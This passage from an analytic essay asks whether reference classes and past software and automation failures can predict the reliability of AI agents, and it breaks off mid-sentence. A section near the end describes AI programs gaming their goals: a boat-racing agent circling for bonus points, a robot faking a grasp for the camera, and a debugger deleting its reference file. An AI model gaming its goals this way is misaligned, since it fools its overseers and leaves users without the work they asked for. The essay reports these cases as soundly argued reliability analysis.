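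Most of the studies in the review found that reference classes improved forecasts. One study tried four classes on a single building project, ranging from construction in general to the finishing of offices. Reference class forecasting outperformed other methods only when the class was similar enough to the project. A study of a large Danish public project found no improvement, and one of Icelandic roads found little need for any because the existing forecasts were good. Applying uplifts from a reference class to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building.

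Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, tested how narrow a class should be. They asked 76 project managers in Belgium and Italy which properties make two projects similar, and used the six best answers to sort 52 real projects into classes. They then corrected each project's original forecast by the typical error in its class. With classes based on one property, the correction improved duration forecasts by 2.2 percentage points and cost forecasts by 1.1. The gains grew to 6.9 and 3.8 points with five properties, then fell slightly with six.

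This supports the preference for narrower classes when the features are relevant, but it doesn't show that five properties is the best number in general. If each property had only two possible values, five properties would give 32 possible classes for 52 projects, so some of these forecasts must rest on very few cases. The difference between five properties and six could easily be luck. In the journal version, *Practical application of reference class forecasting for cost and time estimations*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) conclude that more properties improve accuracy but make the results less reliable, because the classes shrink.

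Regrouping the same US transit projects changed both the cost and schedule uplifts, according to the blog post *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026). Planners usually sort transit projects by official category, such as light rail or metro. A researcher instead had an algorithm group them by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and type of trains, without looking at what they had cost. The post doesn't report how much the uplifts changed or which grouping gave better forecasts, so it shows that the choice of grouping matters but doesn't show how to choose. It recommends that planners justify their definition of similarity, try others, and report how much the forecast changes, which would also be good practice in arguments about AI.

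### Letting an algorithm choose

Theising had far more data, with records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019, and used it to compare thousands of ways of choosing a class. Each forecast covered a firm's sales growth over the next one, three, five or ten years. For each firm, an algorithm searched earlier years for the firms most like it in traits such as size, profit margin and past growth. The forecast was the full range of growth those firms went on to have, with the frequency of each outcome.

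Theising judged the forecasts by their calibration. If they are well calibrated, 10% of firms end up below the 10th percentile of their forecast, half end up below the median, and so on. The table gives the average gap between the forecast share and the actual share at nine such percentiles, in percentage points.

| How the class was chosen | 1 year ahead | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best algorithm with several variables | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
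| Best single variable | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| All firms in a recent period | 0.50 | 1.03 | 1.59 |
| Firms in the same industry | 0.73 | 1.58 | 2.37 |

The best algorithm reduced the error by between 38% and 71% compared with the best single variable, depending on how far ahead it was forecasting. Comparing a firm with others in its industry, as analysts routinely do, was worse than not selecting similar firms at all. The obvious class, the one that shares the new case's label, may not be the most useful. That is a reason to doubt comparisons that group AI with other software simply because it is software.

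The best algorithms also used a loose definition of similarity. They condensed the variables into two or three composite variables, then included any firm that was close to the new firm on at least one of them. Algorithms that required firms to be close on all of them usually did worse.

These results have limits, though. A well-calibrated forecast may not be useful, since someone who gives every firm the same broad range of outcomes can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing a growing firm from a failing one. Theising did not try to reward narrow forecasts, and industry classes might look better on a test that did. The winning methods were also picked from 67,420 combinations for each forecast horizon, using the same scores that appear in the table. With that many candidates, some will do well partly by luck. Finally, the study counted only firms that survived to the end of the period,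 and only about 48% lasted ten years. That restriction is reasonable for a study of sales growth, but a class that leaves out the cases that disappeared would be a bad guide to reliability.

An algorithm like this needs thousands of past cases described by the same variables and judged by the same measure of success. Data on sales growth meet that condition, but the separate records of software and human institutions do not.

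### Experiments with a few analogies

When there are too few similar cases to calculate a frequency, forecasters can still use analogies systematically. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to list as many analogies as they could, rate each one's similarity to the case at hand, and say which outcome it implied. An administrator then derived a forecast from the answers, so that the experts could not simply pick the analogy that suited them.

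In a test of structured analogies, experts predicted what the parties to eight conflicts would decide. Experts using no particular method were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance, compared with 46% for those using structured analogies. The figure rose to 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. These experts probably knew more about such conflicts to begin with, so their accuracy may not be due entirely to the method.

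A later test by Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, reported in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, was less encouraging. They gave business students a disguised description of a real space mission and asked what share of its objectives it would achieve. With five possible answers, random guesses would be right 20% of the time. About 23% of the students were right without a method and 27% with a simplified version of structured analogies. When students discussed their analogies in groups, 57% of the groups were right.

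The improvement from 23% to 27% is too small to mean much with around fifty students and a single mission. The group result is larger, but there were only eight groups, they had laptops and internet access, and the students had already worked on the same problem twice. It is hard to know how much the analogies contributed.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer combined the two approaches in 2012. They started with a reference class but gave more weight to the cases that people judged most similar to the new one. According to Cantarelli and colleagues, this method produced better forecasts in the 2012 experiments than regression models, which estimate an outcome from a formula fitted to past data. The method could suit AI, where some members of any class are much more relevant than others. But the forecast then depends directly on the forecaster's judgement of similarity, which in an argument about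 AI may depend on the answer the forecaster prefers. To avoid picking too few cases or overly favourable ones, Lovallo and his colleagues recommended collecting a large pool of cases and then selecting from it by stated criteria.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Some of superforecasters' predictions about AI can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament for superforecasters and experts in various fields. Superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students, by 2025. The experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. On three standard tests of AI models, superforecasters gave between 7% and 20% to the results that models achieved, while the experts gave between 21% and 44%.

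Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the one with the better general record underestimated it more. This is only weak evidence that base rates fail for AI, because all four questions concern one technology over the same few years, and a single mistake about the pace of progress could account for all the errors. It is also unclear whether reference classes were to blame. Two forecasters could both have taken an outside view and still disagreed, since one who used the record of earlier technologies would have expected slow progress, while one who used the recent record of AI test scores might have expected much faster progress.

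The questions were also about what AI would be able to do, not how reliably it would do it. A model that can win a gold medal can still make mistakes when processing a customer's refund. The results are a reason to doubt confident forecasts that AI will be unable to do something, but they don't show whether forecasts of its failure rate will be too high or too low.

### Cases with no close predecessors

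None of these studies tests how well reference classes work for something without close predecessors. Many building projects preceded the 52 that Servranckx and colleagues studied, and thousands of firms preceded any that Theising's algorithm had to match. Even the space mission followed missions to other planets.

Chang and colleagues point out that in the tournaments, using comparison classes was associated with better accuracy even on events that sceptics considered unique, such as Greece leaving the eurozone or Russia intervening in Syria. This is the best evidence that a seemingly unprecedented case can still have a useful base rate. But many tournament questions about such events are about whether something dramatic will happen within a few months, and a forecaster can do well on them by remembering that it usually doesn't. Forecasters have no such default for the failure rate of a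 new kind of AI.

Kahneman and Tversky doubted that their procedure could cover every problem. They described some problems as "essentially unique", with little or no relevant record, such as predicting the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukaemia. In such cases, they wrote, the expert has to rely on the details of the case alone. But they were willing to use quite broad classes. To predict England's share of the world market for a future kind of urban transport, they suggested starting from its share in other advanced technologies and adjusting for the trend.

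Engineers now face the same choice with fusion power plants. Nobody has built one, so there are no past costs to base a forecast on. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to use other projects that were equally new and complex. This seems reasonable, but nobody can check it until several fusion plants exist, and those plants will then be a better reference class.

A proper test would need many inventions that were each the first of their kind, with forecasters choosing comparison classes before anyone knew how the inventions turned out. Choosing afterwards is too easy, because once we know that an invention succeeded, we readily think of earlier successes it resembles.

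## Arguing from the failures of simple automation

People who expect advanced AI to be unreliable often begin with a few famous failures of simpler machines. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine gave patients lethal overdoses because of a program that one person had written. Engineers could have read every line of the program, and they still missed the fault. Nobody can read a frontier model that way, and the model has to handle far more varied situations. They conclude that if competent people could not make the simpler machine reliable, we should expect a frontier model to fail at least as often.

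Arnold and Toner (2021) strengthened this argument in two ways in *AI Accidents*. Unlike space shuttles or nuclear plants, AI will be used almost everywhere, so it will have many more chances to go wrong. It is also good enough at some tasks that even expert users may come to trust it without checking.

The argument requires only that advanced AI fail at least as often as simple machines. It does not require a base rate for simple machines, which a handful of notorious accidents cannot provide. The comparison depends on the seldom-stated premise that failure becomes more likely as complexity rises, whatever causes the failure.

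### Complexity and failure

The arithmetic behind the premise is the same as for repeated tasks, with parts in place of tasks. If a system needs all its parts to work, and each part independently fails one time in 100,000, a system with 1,000 parts fails about 1% of the time and one with 100,000 parts fails about 63% of the time.

But many parts exist to catch the failures of other parts. Suppose that a false reading from one sensor can crash an aircraft, and that a sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 100,000. If the controls act only when two independent sensors agree, the danger falls to about one in 10 billion. The safer design is the more complex one. (The gain is much smaller if one cause, such as ice, can mislead both sensors.)

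Whole machines can also become safer without becoming simpler. *The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) gives the example of the US Navy, which used to lose a submarine every three years on average. After one sank in 1963, the navy set up a safety programme that accepts only verifiable evidence. In the next 54 years it lost no submarine in the programme, whereas at the old rate it would have lost about eighteen.

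The weaker premise that complexity makes hidden faults more likely still holds, and almost any large program will contain some that nobody has found. How much harm these faults do depends on what surrounds them, so the three most cited failures need to be examined one cause at a time.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with either electrons or X-rays. It made X-rays by firing an electron beam about a hundred times stronger than the one it used for electron treatment, and a turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven of these machines, which gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the overdoses from lawsuits and official records.

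At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she wanted "e" for electrons, then moved the cursor back up and corrected it. The program took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets one after another, but it checked for corrections only while setting the first, so a fast typist could finish a correction in the remaining seconds without the program detecting it. The turntable then moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

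The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as she had after many harmless stoppages. The patient was prescribed 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000, and he died five months after the treatment.

An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same fault. At a teaching centre in Chicago, its fuses blew as often as three times a week when new students were learning to use it, then the trouble stopped for months. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist worked out that the students' unusual editing was triggering the same bug. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had independent circuits that stopped the beam. The manufacturer had left most of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software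 instead.

The same bug was a nuisance in one machine but lethal in the other, because the second lacked a safeguard that the first had. Accidents rarely allow a comparison this close to a controlled experiment, and this one counts against the hidden premise.

The same cause can easily reappear with an AI agent. Suppose a shop's refund screen doesn't check whether an order has already been refunded, because the clerks who used it would have noticed. When an agent takes over the screen, the missing check matters for the first time, even though the screen has worked for years. In *AGI risk*, the blogger technicalities (2021) describes a death with a similar cause. A self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking, which Uber had switched off.

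### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million while handling 212 small customer orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg filled a customer's order by sending out smaller ones, and it counted the shares traded so that it would stop once the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

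Seven years later, the firm wrote new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a count to stop it. It made 4 million trades in 45 minutes.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails that named the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once the trouble began, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those began running Power Peg too.

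This cause of failure still applies to AI agents, though in a changed form. A company still has to update the ordinary software around an agent, and it can still miss a server. An agent can also pick up outdated material, such as an instruction that someone forgot to delete or a policy document that is no longer correct.

Greater capability seems more likely to prevent the runaway trading than to fix any other cause in these three cases. Nothing in Power Peg represented what the orders were for, so it could not detect that it had traded too much. A capable agent with an order for a few hundred shares would probably stop if it could see that it had already traded millions. It might also have read the e-mails.

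### The 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS used only one.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than twenty times on a Lion Air flight while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. Less than five months later the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The two crashes killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots, yet relied on them to cope if it malfunctioned. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more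 than ten seconds to respond, while federal guidelines assume a response within four.

The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft developed the same fault. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the spare seat, realised what was happening and told the crew to cut the power to the controls that MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain's log entry did not mention this. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including gaps in the log and the reliance on a single sensor.

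The Therac-25 had coding errors, but MCAS did what its designers had specified, and the specification was wrong. Leveson writes that nearly all accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements. The problem is different for AI agents because they rarely get complete requirements. A user asks for something in a sentence or two and the model works out the rest. A good model might treat twenty reversals by a pilot as evidence that something was wrong, which MCAS was not designed to do. But inspectors have no complete specification to check for mistakes beforehand.

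An agent can avoid trusting a single input, for example by checking a customer's claim against a second record if it has access to one. Asking another copy of the same model to check the claim is much weaker protection, because a misleading document may well fool both copies (a common-cause failure).

Operators' ignorance is harder for AI developers to fix than it was for Boeing. Boeing knew what MCAS did and could have put it in the manual. The developer of a trained model can describe how it usually behaves but cannot list everything it will do.

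### Operators as a backstop

Many companies that deploy agents rely on people as Boeing relied on pilots, by having someone watch the agent or approve its actions. The psychologist Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating an industrial process can add to the problems with its human operators instead of removing them. Operators are usually left responsible for abnormal conditions. Because they no longer run the plant day to day, they gradually lose the skill to run it, yet they have to take over when it is behaving strangely. The rest of the time, they monitor a machine that rarely goes wrong, which people do badly.

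Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes an error on one request in 100 and a reviewer catches 90% of the errors, so that one request in 1,000 goes wrong unnoticed. A better agent then makes a tenth as many errors. The reviewer now sees very few errors, gets out of the habit of looking closely, and catches only 20% of them. Unnoticed errors fall to 0.8 in 1,000 requests, a drop of only a fifth, even though the agent makes a tenth as many errors as before.

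Bainbridge's argument does not provide a number for how far the catch rate falls, which is an empirical question. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable in three fields that depend heavily on it, but that the ironies remained. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's ideas to office work in which AI agents do the tasks and a person monitors them.

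The problem has partial remedies. Airlines make pilots practise emergencies in simulators, and a company could put deliberate errors in a reviewer's queue to keep the reviewer alert. Some checks don't need a person, and an automatic test of a program's output works as well on the thousandth run as on the first. The problem is worst where only human judgement can tell good work from bad.

Bainbridge's argument therefore supports the pessimists' conclusion, but for a different reason. The difficulty grows as the machine gets more reliable, whether or not it gets more complex.

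### Why lists of failures give no rate

These cases show how machines fail, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how much the machines were used. Even for the Therac-25, the rate depends on whether we count machines or treatment sessions. The six overdoses happened at four clinics, so four of the eleven machines, or 36%, seriously overdosed someone. The Tyler clinic, however, had treated more than 500 patients over two years before its first serious accident. The man who died there had been scheduled for about 33 sessions. If other patients had around 30 each, the machine had completed some 15,000 sessions, and its two overdoses come to roughly one in 7,500 sessions.

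This machine, one of the most notorious in the history of software, therefore completed about 99.99% of its tasks without serious harm. Its minor faults were far more common. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days.

Collections of AI failures usually don't include a measure of how much the systems were used. Most entries in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near misses involving AI, come from news reports. Journalists cover a chatbot that insults a customer but not ordinary customer service chats, so the archive tends to contain striking incidents, and it has no matching record of uneventful use.

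Published lists have similar gaps, and their compilers also have to decide what to include. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) deliberately included a broad range of systems, because people stop calling a technology AI once it is commonplace. Their list includes the Therac-25, a warehouse robot that punctured a container of bear spray, and a digital exchange that lost $137 million when the only person with the master password died. It also includes Chinese censorship software that worked as intended, because many people would consider the results harmful. This is a reasonable way to collect examples of what can go wrong, but the examples are too different to form a reference class.

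Scott and Yampolskiy also mention an earlier timeline by Yampolskiy, in which failures grew exponentially in frequency and severity. One would expect the number of failures to rise even if AI were improving. If people use AI ten times as much and each use is half as likely to fail, the number of failures rises fivefold.

Changes in reporting can have the same effect. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the medical device regulator knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. If that share rose from 1% to 2%, the recorded total would double without any device becoming more dangerous.

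Lists of failures are not always reliable about causes either. According to technicalities, the software in the car that killed Herzberg kept switching its classification of her between a bicycle and a person. Scott and Yampolskiy describe what seems to be the same death, but write that the software dismissed the pedestrian as a false alarm, because reacting to too many false alarms had made the ride jerky. Both accounts could be partly right. But they suggest different remedies, because better perception might fix the first problem, while the second reflects a choice to put comfort ahead of caution.

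A list of failures is much more useful when it includes how many times the system was used. The same post by technicalities reports that 1% of robotic operations involve accidents, and attributes about a fifth of those to the machine. That is about two machine failures per 1,000 operations, a rate one can compare with the record of ordinary surgery. The rate is a weak guide to the reliability of autonomous AI, because surgeons control these robots throughout.

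Engineers without a track record to rely on sometimes calculate a probability of failure instead, which can be worse than having no figure at all. The Therac-25's safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification, and left out programming errors. After a radiation overdose in Ontario, the manufacturer replaced a suspect switch and announced that the new design was at least 100,000 times safer. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that figure as a reason they had not blamed the machine for a patient's burns.

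Leveson writes that in every software accident she has studied over thirty years, a risk assessment had persuaded decision makers that the accident could not happen. Her sample can't show how often such assessments are wrong, since nobody investigates the ones that turned out to be right. But her finding is a good reason to distrust a very low estimate of risk when no record of use supports it.

### Failures that capability cures and failures that grow with it

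The main objection to arguing from simple automation is that these machines failed because they were rigid. MCAS kept pushing the nose down because its rule required it, and Power Peg kept trading because its code had no condition for stopping. A system that understands what its users want would avoid many such failures. On this view, the argument is backwards because the added complexity makes the new machine safer.

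In 2021 Arnold and Toner described AI systems as often lacking any semblance of common sense. They pointed out that a human employee could tell that a goal of maximising engagement did not justify promoting illegal content, whereas a machine learning system could only follow the rule it was given. Today's frontier models routinely make that kind of inference. Anyone who still relies on the 2021 description is comparing today's AI with its predecessors, which are also a poor reference class.

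The reply is that capability brings failures of its own, because a system that is better at searching for solutions will find more loopholes in its stated goal. The post by technicalities distinguishes harm "through stupidity" from harm "through intelligence", and gives examples of programs that met their stated goal in a way nobody wanted. A program playing a boat-racing game learned to score points indefinitely by collecting bonuses and never finishing the race. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. A debugging program, which scored well when its output matched a reference file, deleted the file and produced no output.

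These examples are weaker evidence about advanced AI than they seem. None of the programs had any representation of what its designers wanted beyond the score, so they pursued the score ingeniously but rigidly. A language model can usually identify deleting the reference file as cheating, but whether it refrains depends on its training. Evidence on that has to come from incidents and tests with current agents.

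A more secure version of the reply is that people give a more capable AI system more work, wider permissions and less supervision. The number of failures can then rise even as the failure rate falls, and each failure may do more damage because the system can now move money or change records. Someone who says that AI will fail more than simple automation did could therefore be right about the number of failures per year even if AI fails at a smaller share of its tasks.

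So the step from simple machines to complex ones does not hold for every cause. It is weakest for rigidity. It holds up much better for missing safeguards, unread warnings and operators who don't know what the machine can do, because these come from the organisation around the machine, and a cleverer machine does not remove them. (Normal accident theory, which blames the structure of the whole system, takes this idea further.)

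This class is most informative about rare, severe accidents. It shows how they happen and which safeguards to keep, but not how often to expect them. It adds little about routine errors, which people can count directly in the AI systems they already use. It offers almost no evidence about competent misconduct, because the Therac-25, Power Peg and MCAS had no aims that they could pursue against their users' wishes. The closest precedent in this material is the game-playing agent that steered its boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race.

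## Arguing from the record of complex software

The software in an airliner, a telephone exchange or an operating system can have millions of lines of code, and no one person understands all of it, yet it generally works. People who expect advanced AI to be reliable cite such systems, along with Google Maps, as proof that something can be too complex to understand and still work well.

This is a good answer to the claim that complexity makes failure inevitable, because a single counterexample refutes that claim without any need for a base rate. But it doesn't show that AI will be reliable. For that, AI would have to share whatever makes some complex software reliable, and plenty of complex software works badly.

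### How good the record is

Kuhn (1997) studied the outages that American telephone companies reported to their regulator between April 1992 and March 1994. A single switch could contain several million lines of code, but the network was available more than 99.999% of the time, or down for less than about five minutes a year. Software errors caused 14% of the outages. Weighted by the number of customers affected, they caused only 2% of the downtime, while overloads caused 44%.

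These figures probably make software look better than it was. Kuhn counted mismatched software versions, botched upgrades and wrong data entry, which caused another 7% of the downtime, as human error. The period he studied also began two years after AT&T's network failed nationwide, when switches tried to share information about a switch that had gone down. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted over 1,000 outages in 1990 and 1991, each affecting at least 10,000 customers. Local companies had about 80% of these, and they named hardware and software problems as the main causes. Kuhn found 303 outages in his two years, but his data covered only those affecting more than 30,000 customers.

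Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports three fatal accidents in 35.2 million jet flights in 2025, or 0.09 per million. It leaves out the June crash of a Boeing 787 that killed 260 people, because investigators have not yet established the cause. The count covers accidents of many kinds, so the rate of fatal accidents caused by software should be lower.

Rushby (2011) wrote in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to a software error. The two 737 MAX crashes came later, and whether they count against this record depends on the definition of software failure, since MCAS did what its specification required. Rushby already doubted that the record was as good as it looked, because flight software had contributed to several incidents short of a crash and to one accident with serious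 injuries. That software had flown far less than a billion hours, so he estimated that recent aircraft software might fail about once per 10 million hours, or more often.

Software can have many faults and still rarely fail. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 1,000 such faults would fail about once every five years. How often a fault causes a failure depends on how people use the program, and they note that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

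### What produced it

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the life of an aircraft type. Rushby shows how engineers can derive the target of one per billion flight hours from this requirement. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft has 10 systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in 10 ways, there are 100 possible failures. For none of them to be expected in 10 million hours, each must occur less than once per billion hours on average.

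Nobody demonstrates that the software achieves this rate. Developers instead follow the DO-178B guidelines, supplemented in 2012 by a revision, DO-178C. DO-178B sets 66 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 for software that could cause only a minor failure. Developers write detailed requirements, trace each one to the code and the tests, and have people outside the team do some of the checks.

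Rushby finds this puzzling, because regulators want a low failure rate but the objectives are all about correctness. He concludes that the guidelines seem to work rather well, but nobody knows exactly how well or why. Part of the reason may be that investigators study every accident, a new generation of aircraft arrives only every 10 or 20 years, and a few companies with long experience write most of the software. In *Explaining Certification*, Rushby also counts trains and nuclear power among the successes, but perhaps not medical devices, the field that produced the Therac-25.

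The telephone network depended more on recovering from faults. About half the code in a switch was there to detect and correct errors. The network could route calls around a dead switch, and operators watched the system day and night and could often fix a problem by restarting it. The average software outage lasted about two hours, compared with nearly fourteen for storms, floods and other acts of nature. But recovery code can also fail, and 31 of the 44 software outages in Kuhn's data happened while a system was in recovery mode.

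Kuhn points out that a failure of a few seconds hardly affects a telephone network but can destroy an aircraft. AI agents could resemble either. If an agent drafts replies for a clerk to send, the clerk can catch a mistake and try again, but if an agent wires money abroad, a mistake may be impossible to reverse.

### What a trained model has instead

Developers of frontier models also have written requirements for how a model should behave. But the model learns from examples, and nobody can trace a particular requirement to particular weights. These requirements are much vaguer than those for flight software, where, according to Rushby, flawed requirements already cause essentially all failures.

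It is also harder to judge how thoroughly an AI model has been tested. For the most critical flight software, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure whether those tests have exercised the branching decisions in the code. Code that the tests never reach may do something outside the requirements. A model's weights don't divide into branches that can be checked this way, so testers can try a million prompts without knowing what share of the model's possible behaviour they have seen.

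For a few programs, engineers go further and prove mathematically that the code meets its specification. Nobody can prove that a frontier model meets a requirement such as "never give harmful advice", partly because nobody can state the requirement formally. But AI models can now write a program together with a proof of its correctness, and a separate, much simpler program can check the proof, so the user doesn't need to trust the model. This seems to be the clearest case in which AI could match the reliability of the best software, but it covers only work that people can specify exactly.

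Even then, as Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993, a proof applies to a formal description of a system, not to the real system. A proof that MCAS met its specification would not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. We therefore have no base rate for proved software that we could apply to AI-written programs.

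The most obvious difference is that AI companies often replace a model within months, before it can build up a long record, while aircraft makers change their software slowly. Even so, an aircraft software update can go wrong. After an incident on an Airbus A320 in October 2025, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight-control data. Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets needed a software change. Regulators told airlines to go back to an earlier version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data corruption hobbles Airbus fleet, firm orders immediate software fix*. An AI company can also go back to an older model, but only if it has kept one that can do the job.

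Fixed guidelines suit a technology that changes slowly. A safety case may suit AI better, because the developer chooses the methods but must argue, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. AI developers and government institutes have begun to draft safety cases for frontier models. Many of these rely on the claim that the model is not capable of causing some specific harm. That claim is not evidence that the model is reliable, and it will stop being true once models become capable enough. Having a safety case is also little guarantee of safety by itself. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

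Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend ten techniques from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but warn that these will not be enough for catastrophic risks from AI. They aimed to assess those risks, and they left out techniques designed for hardware reliability or for keeping people reliable at routine tasks. The omitted techniques may be more useful to a company that only wants its refund agent to stop making mistakes.

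The most promising counterpart may be a safeguard outside the model. Rushby recommends monitors, small programs that check a few safety requirements and block any output that violates them. A shop's monitor could refuse any refund larger than the amount the customer paid. Suppose the agent attempts such a refund once in 1,000 requests, and there is at most a 1% chance that the monitor has a flaw. The probability of an excessive refund on any one request is then at most 1 in 100,000. But a monitor can only catch what a simple rule can recognise, so this one would allow a refund to a fraudster if the amount was within that limit.

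### What testing can show

For the model itself, developers have to rely mostly on testing. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which drops to 5% when λn is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A single failure in that time raises the bound to about 4.7/n. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once per billion hours, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

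Even the entire history of commercial jet flight is too short for that. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) puts all flying by Western-built commercial jets since 1959 at 1.97 billion hours. At the 2025 rate, the total will reach 3 billion in about 13 years. Those hours are also spread over many kinds of aircraft and many versions of their software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a practical way to measure very high software reliability and found none. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but not enough. At their target of one failure per 10 billion hours, 10,000 copies would have to run for 114 years to produce one failure on average.

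Another idea is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the failure rate would eventually be low enough. But Butler and Finelli calculated that for five of the six programs in the experiment, testers would need more than 100,000 years to find the last bug they had to remove to reach that rate. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

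Some engineers hoped to get ultra-reliable software by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. For the same reason, a company that has one AI model check another should not multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail, even if the models come from different developers.

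These numbers are so large partly because flight software acts ten or more times a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a month, and that engineers can test at ten inputs a second, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same target. An AI agent that makes a few important decisions a day is closer to this system than to flight software, and its developer can run thousands of copies at once. The developer needs realistic test cases and a dependable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests of ordinary software feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the tests are sound.

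If an AI agent completes 3,000 tasks without a failure, its failure rate is probably no higher than 1 in 1,000, and a busy agent can complete that many in a morning. Testing is therefore a good way to measure routine errors. But ruling out a disaster that happens once in a billion tasks would take about 3 billion tasks without one, and the developer will probably have replaced the model before it completes that many.

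Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need such extreme reliability. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further protection had to come from separate safety mechanisms. Testers can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands by running about 30,000 demands without a failure.

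### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate how confident someone with no prior opinion of a system's reliability should be after a failure-free test. If the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

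People usually have some other evidence, such as the developer's past successes. Littlewood and Strigini treat this, in effect, as a reference class argument. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 92%, which is far too low for anyone who has to rule out a catastrophe. The calculation is also valid only if the new product belongs in the same class as the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini say nobody has a convincing way to measure such similarity, for example between building an automatic landing system and building a fly-by-wire system (one in which computers relay the pilot's commands).

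Confidence can rise much further if the software might be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Unlike a machine part, software does not wear out, so this is possible for a small enough program. Rushby writes the bound as

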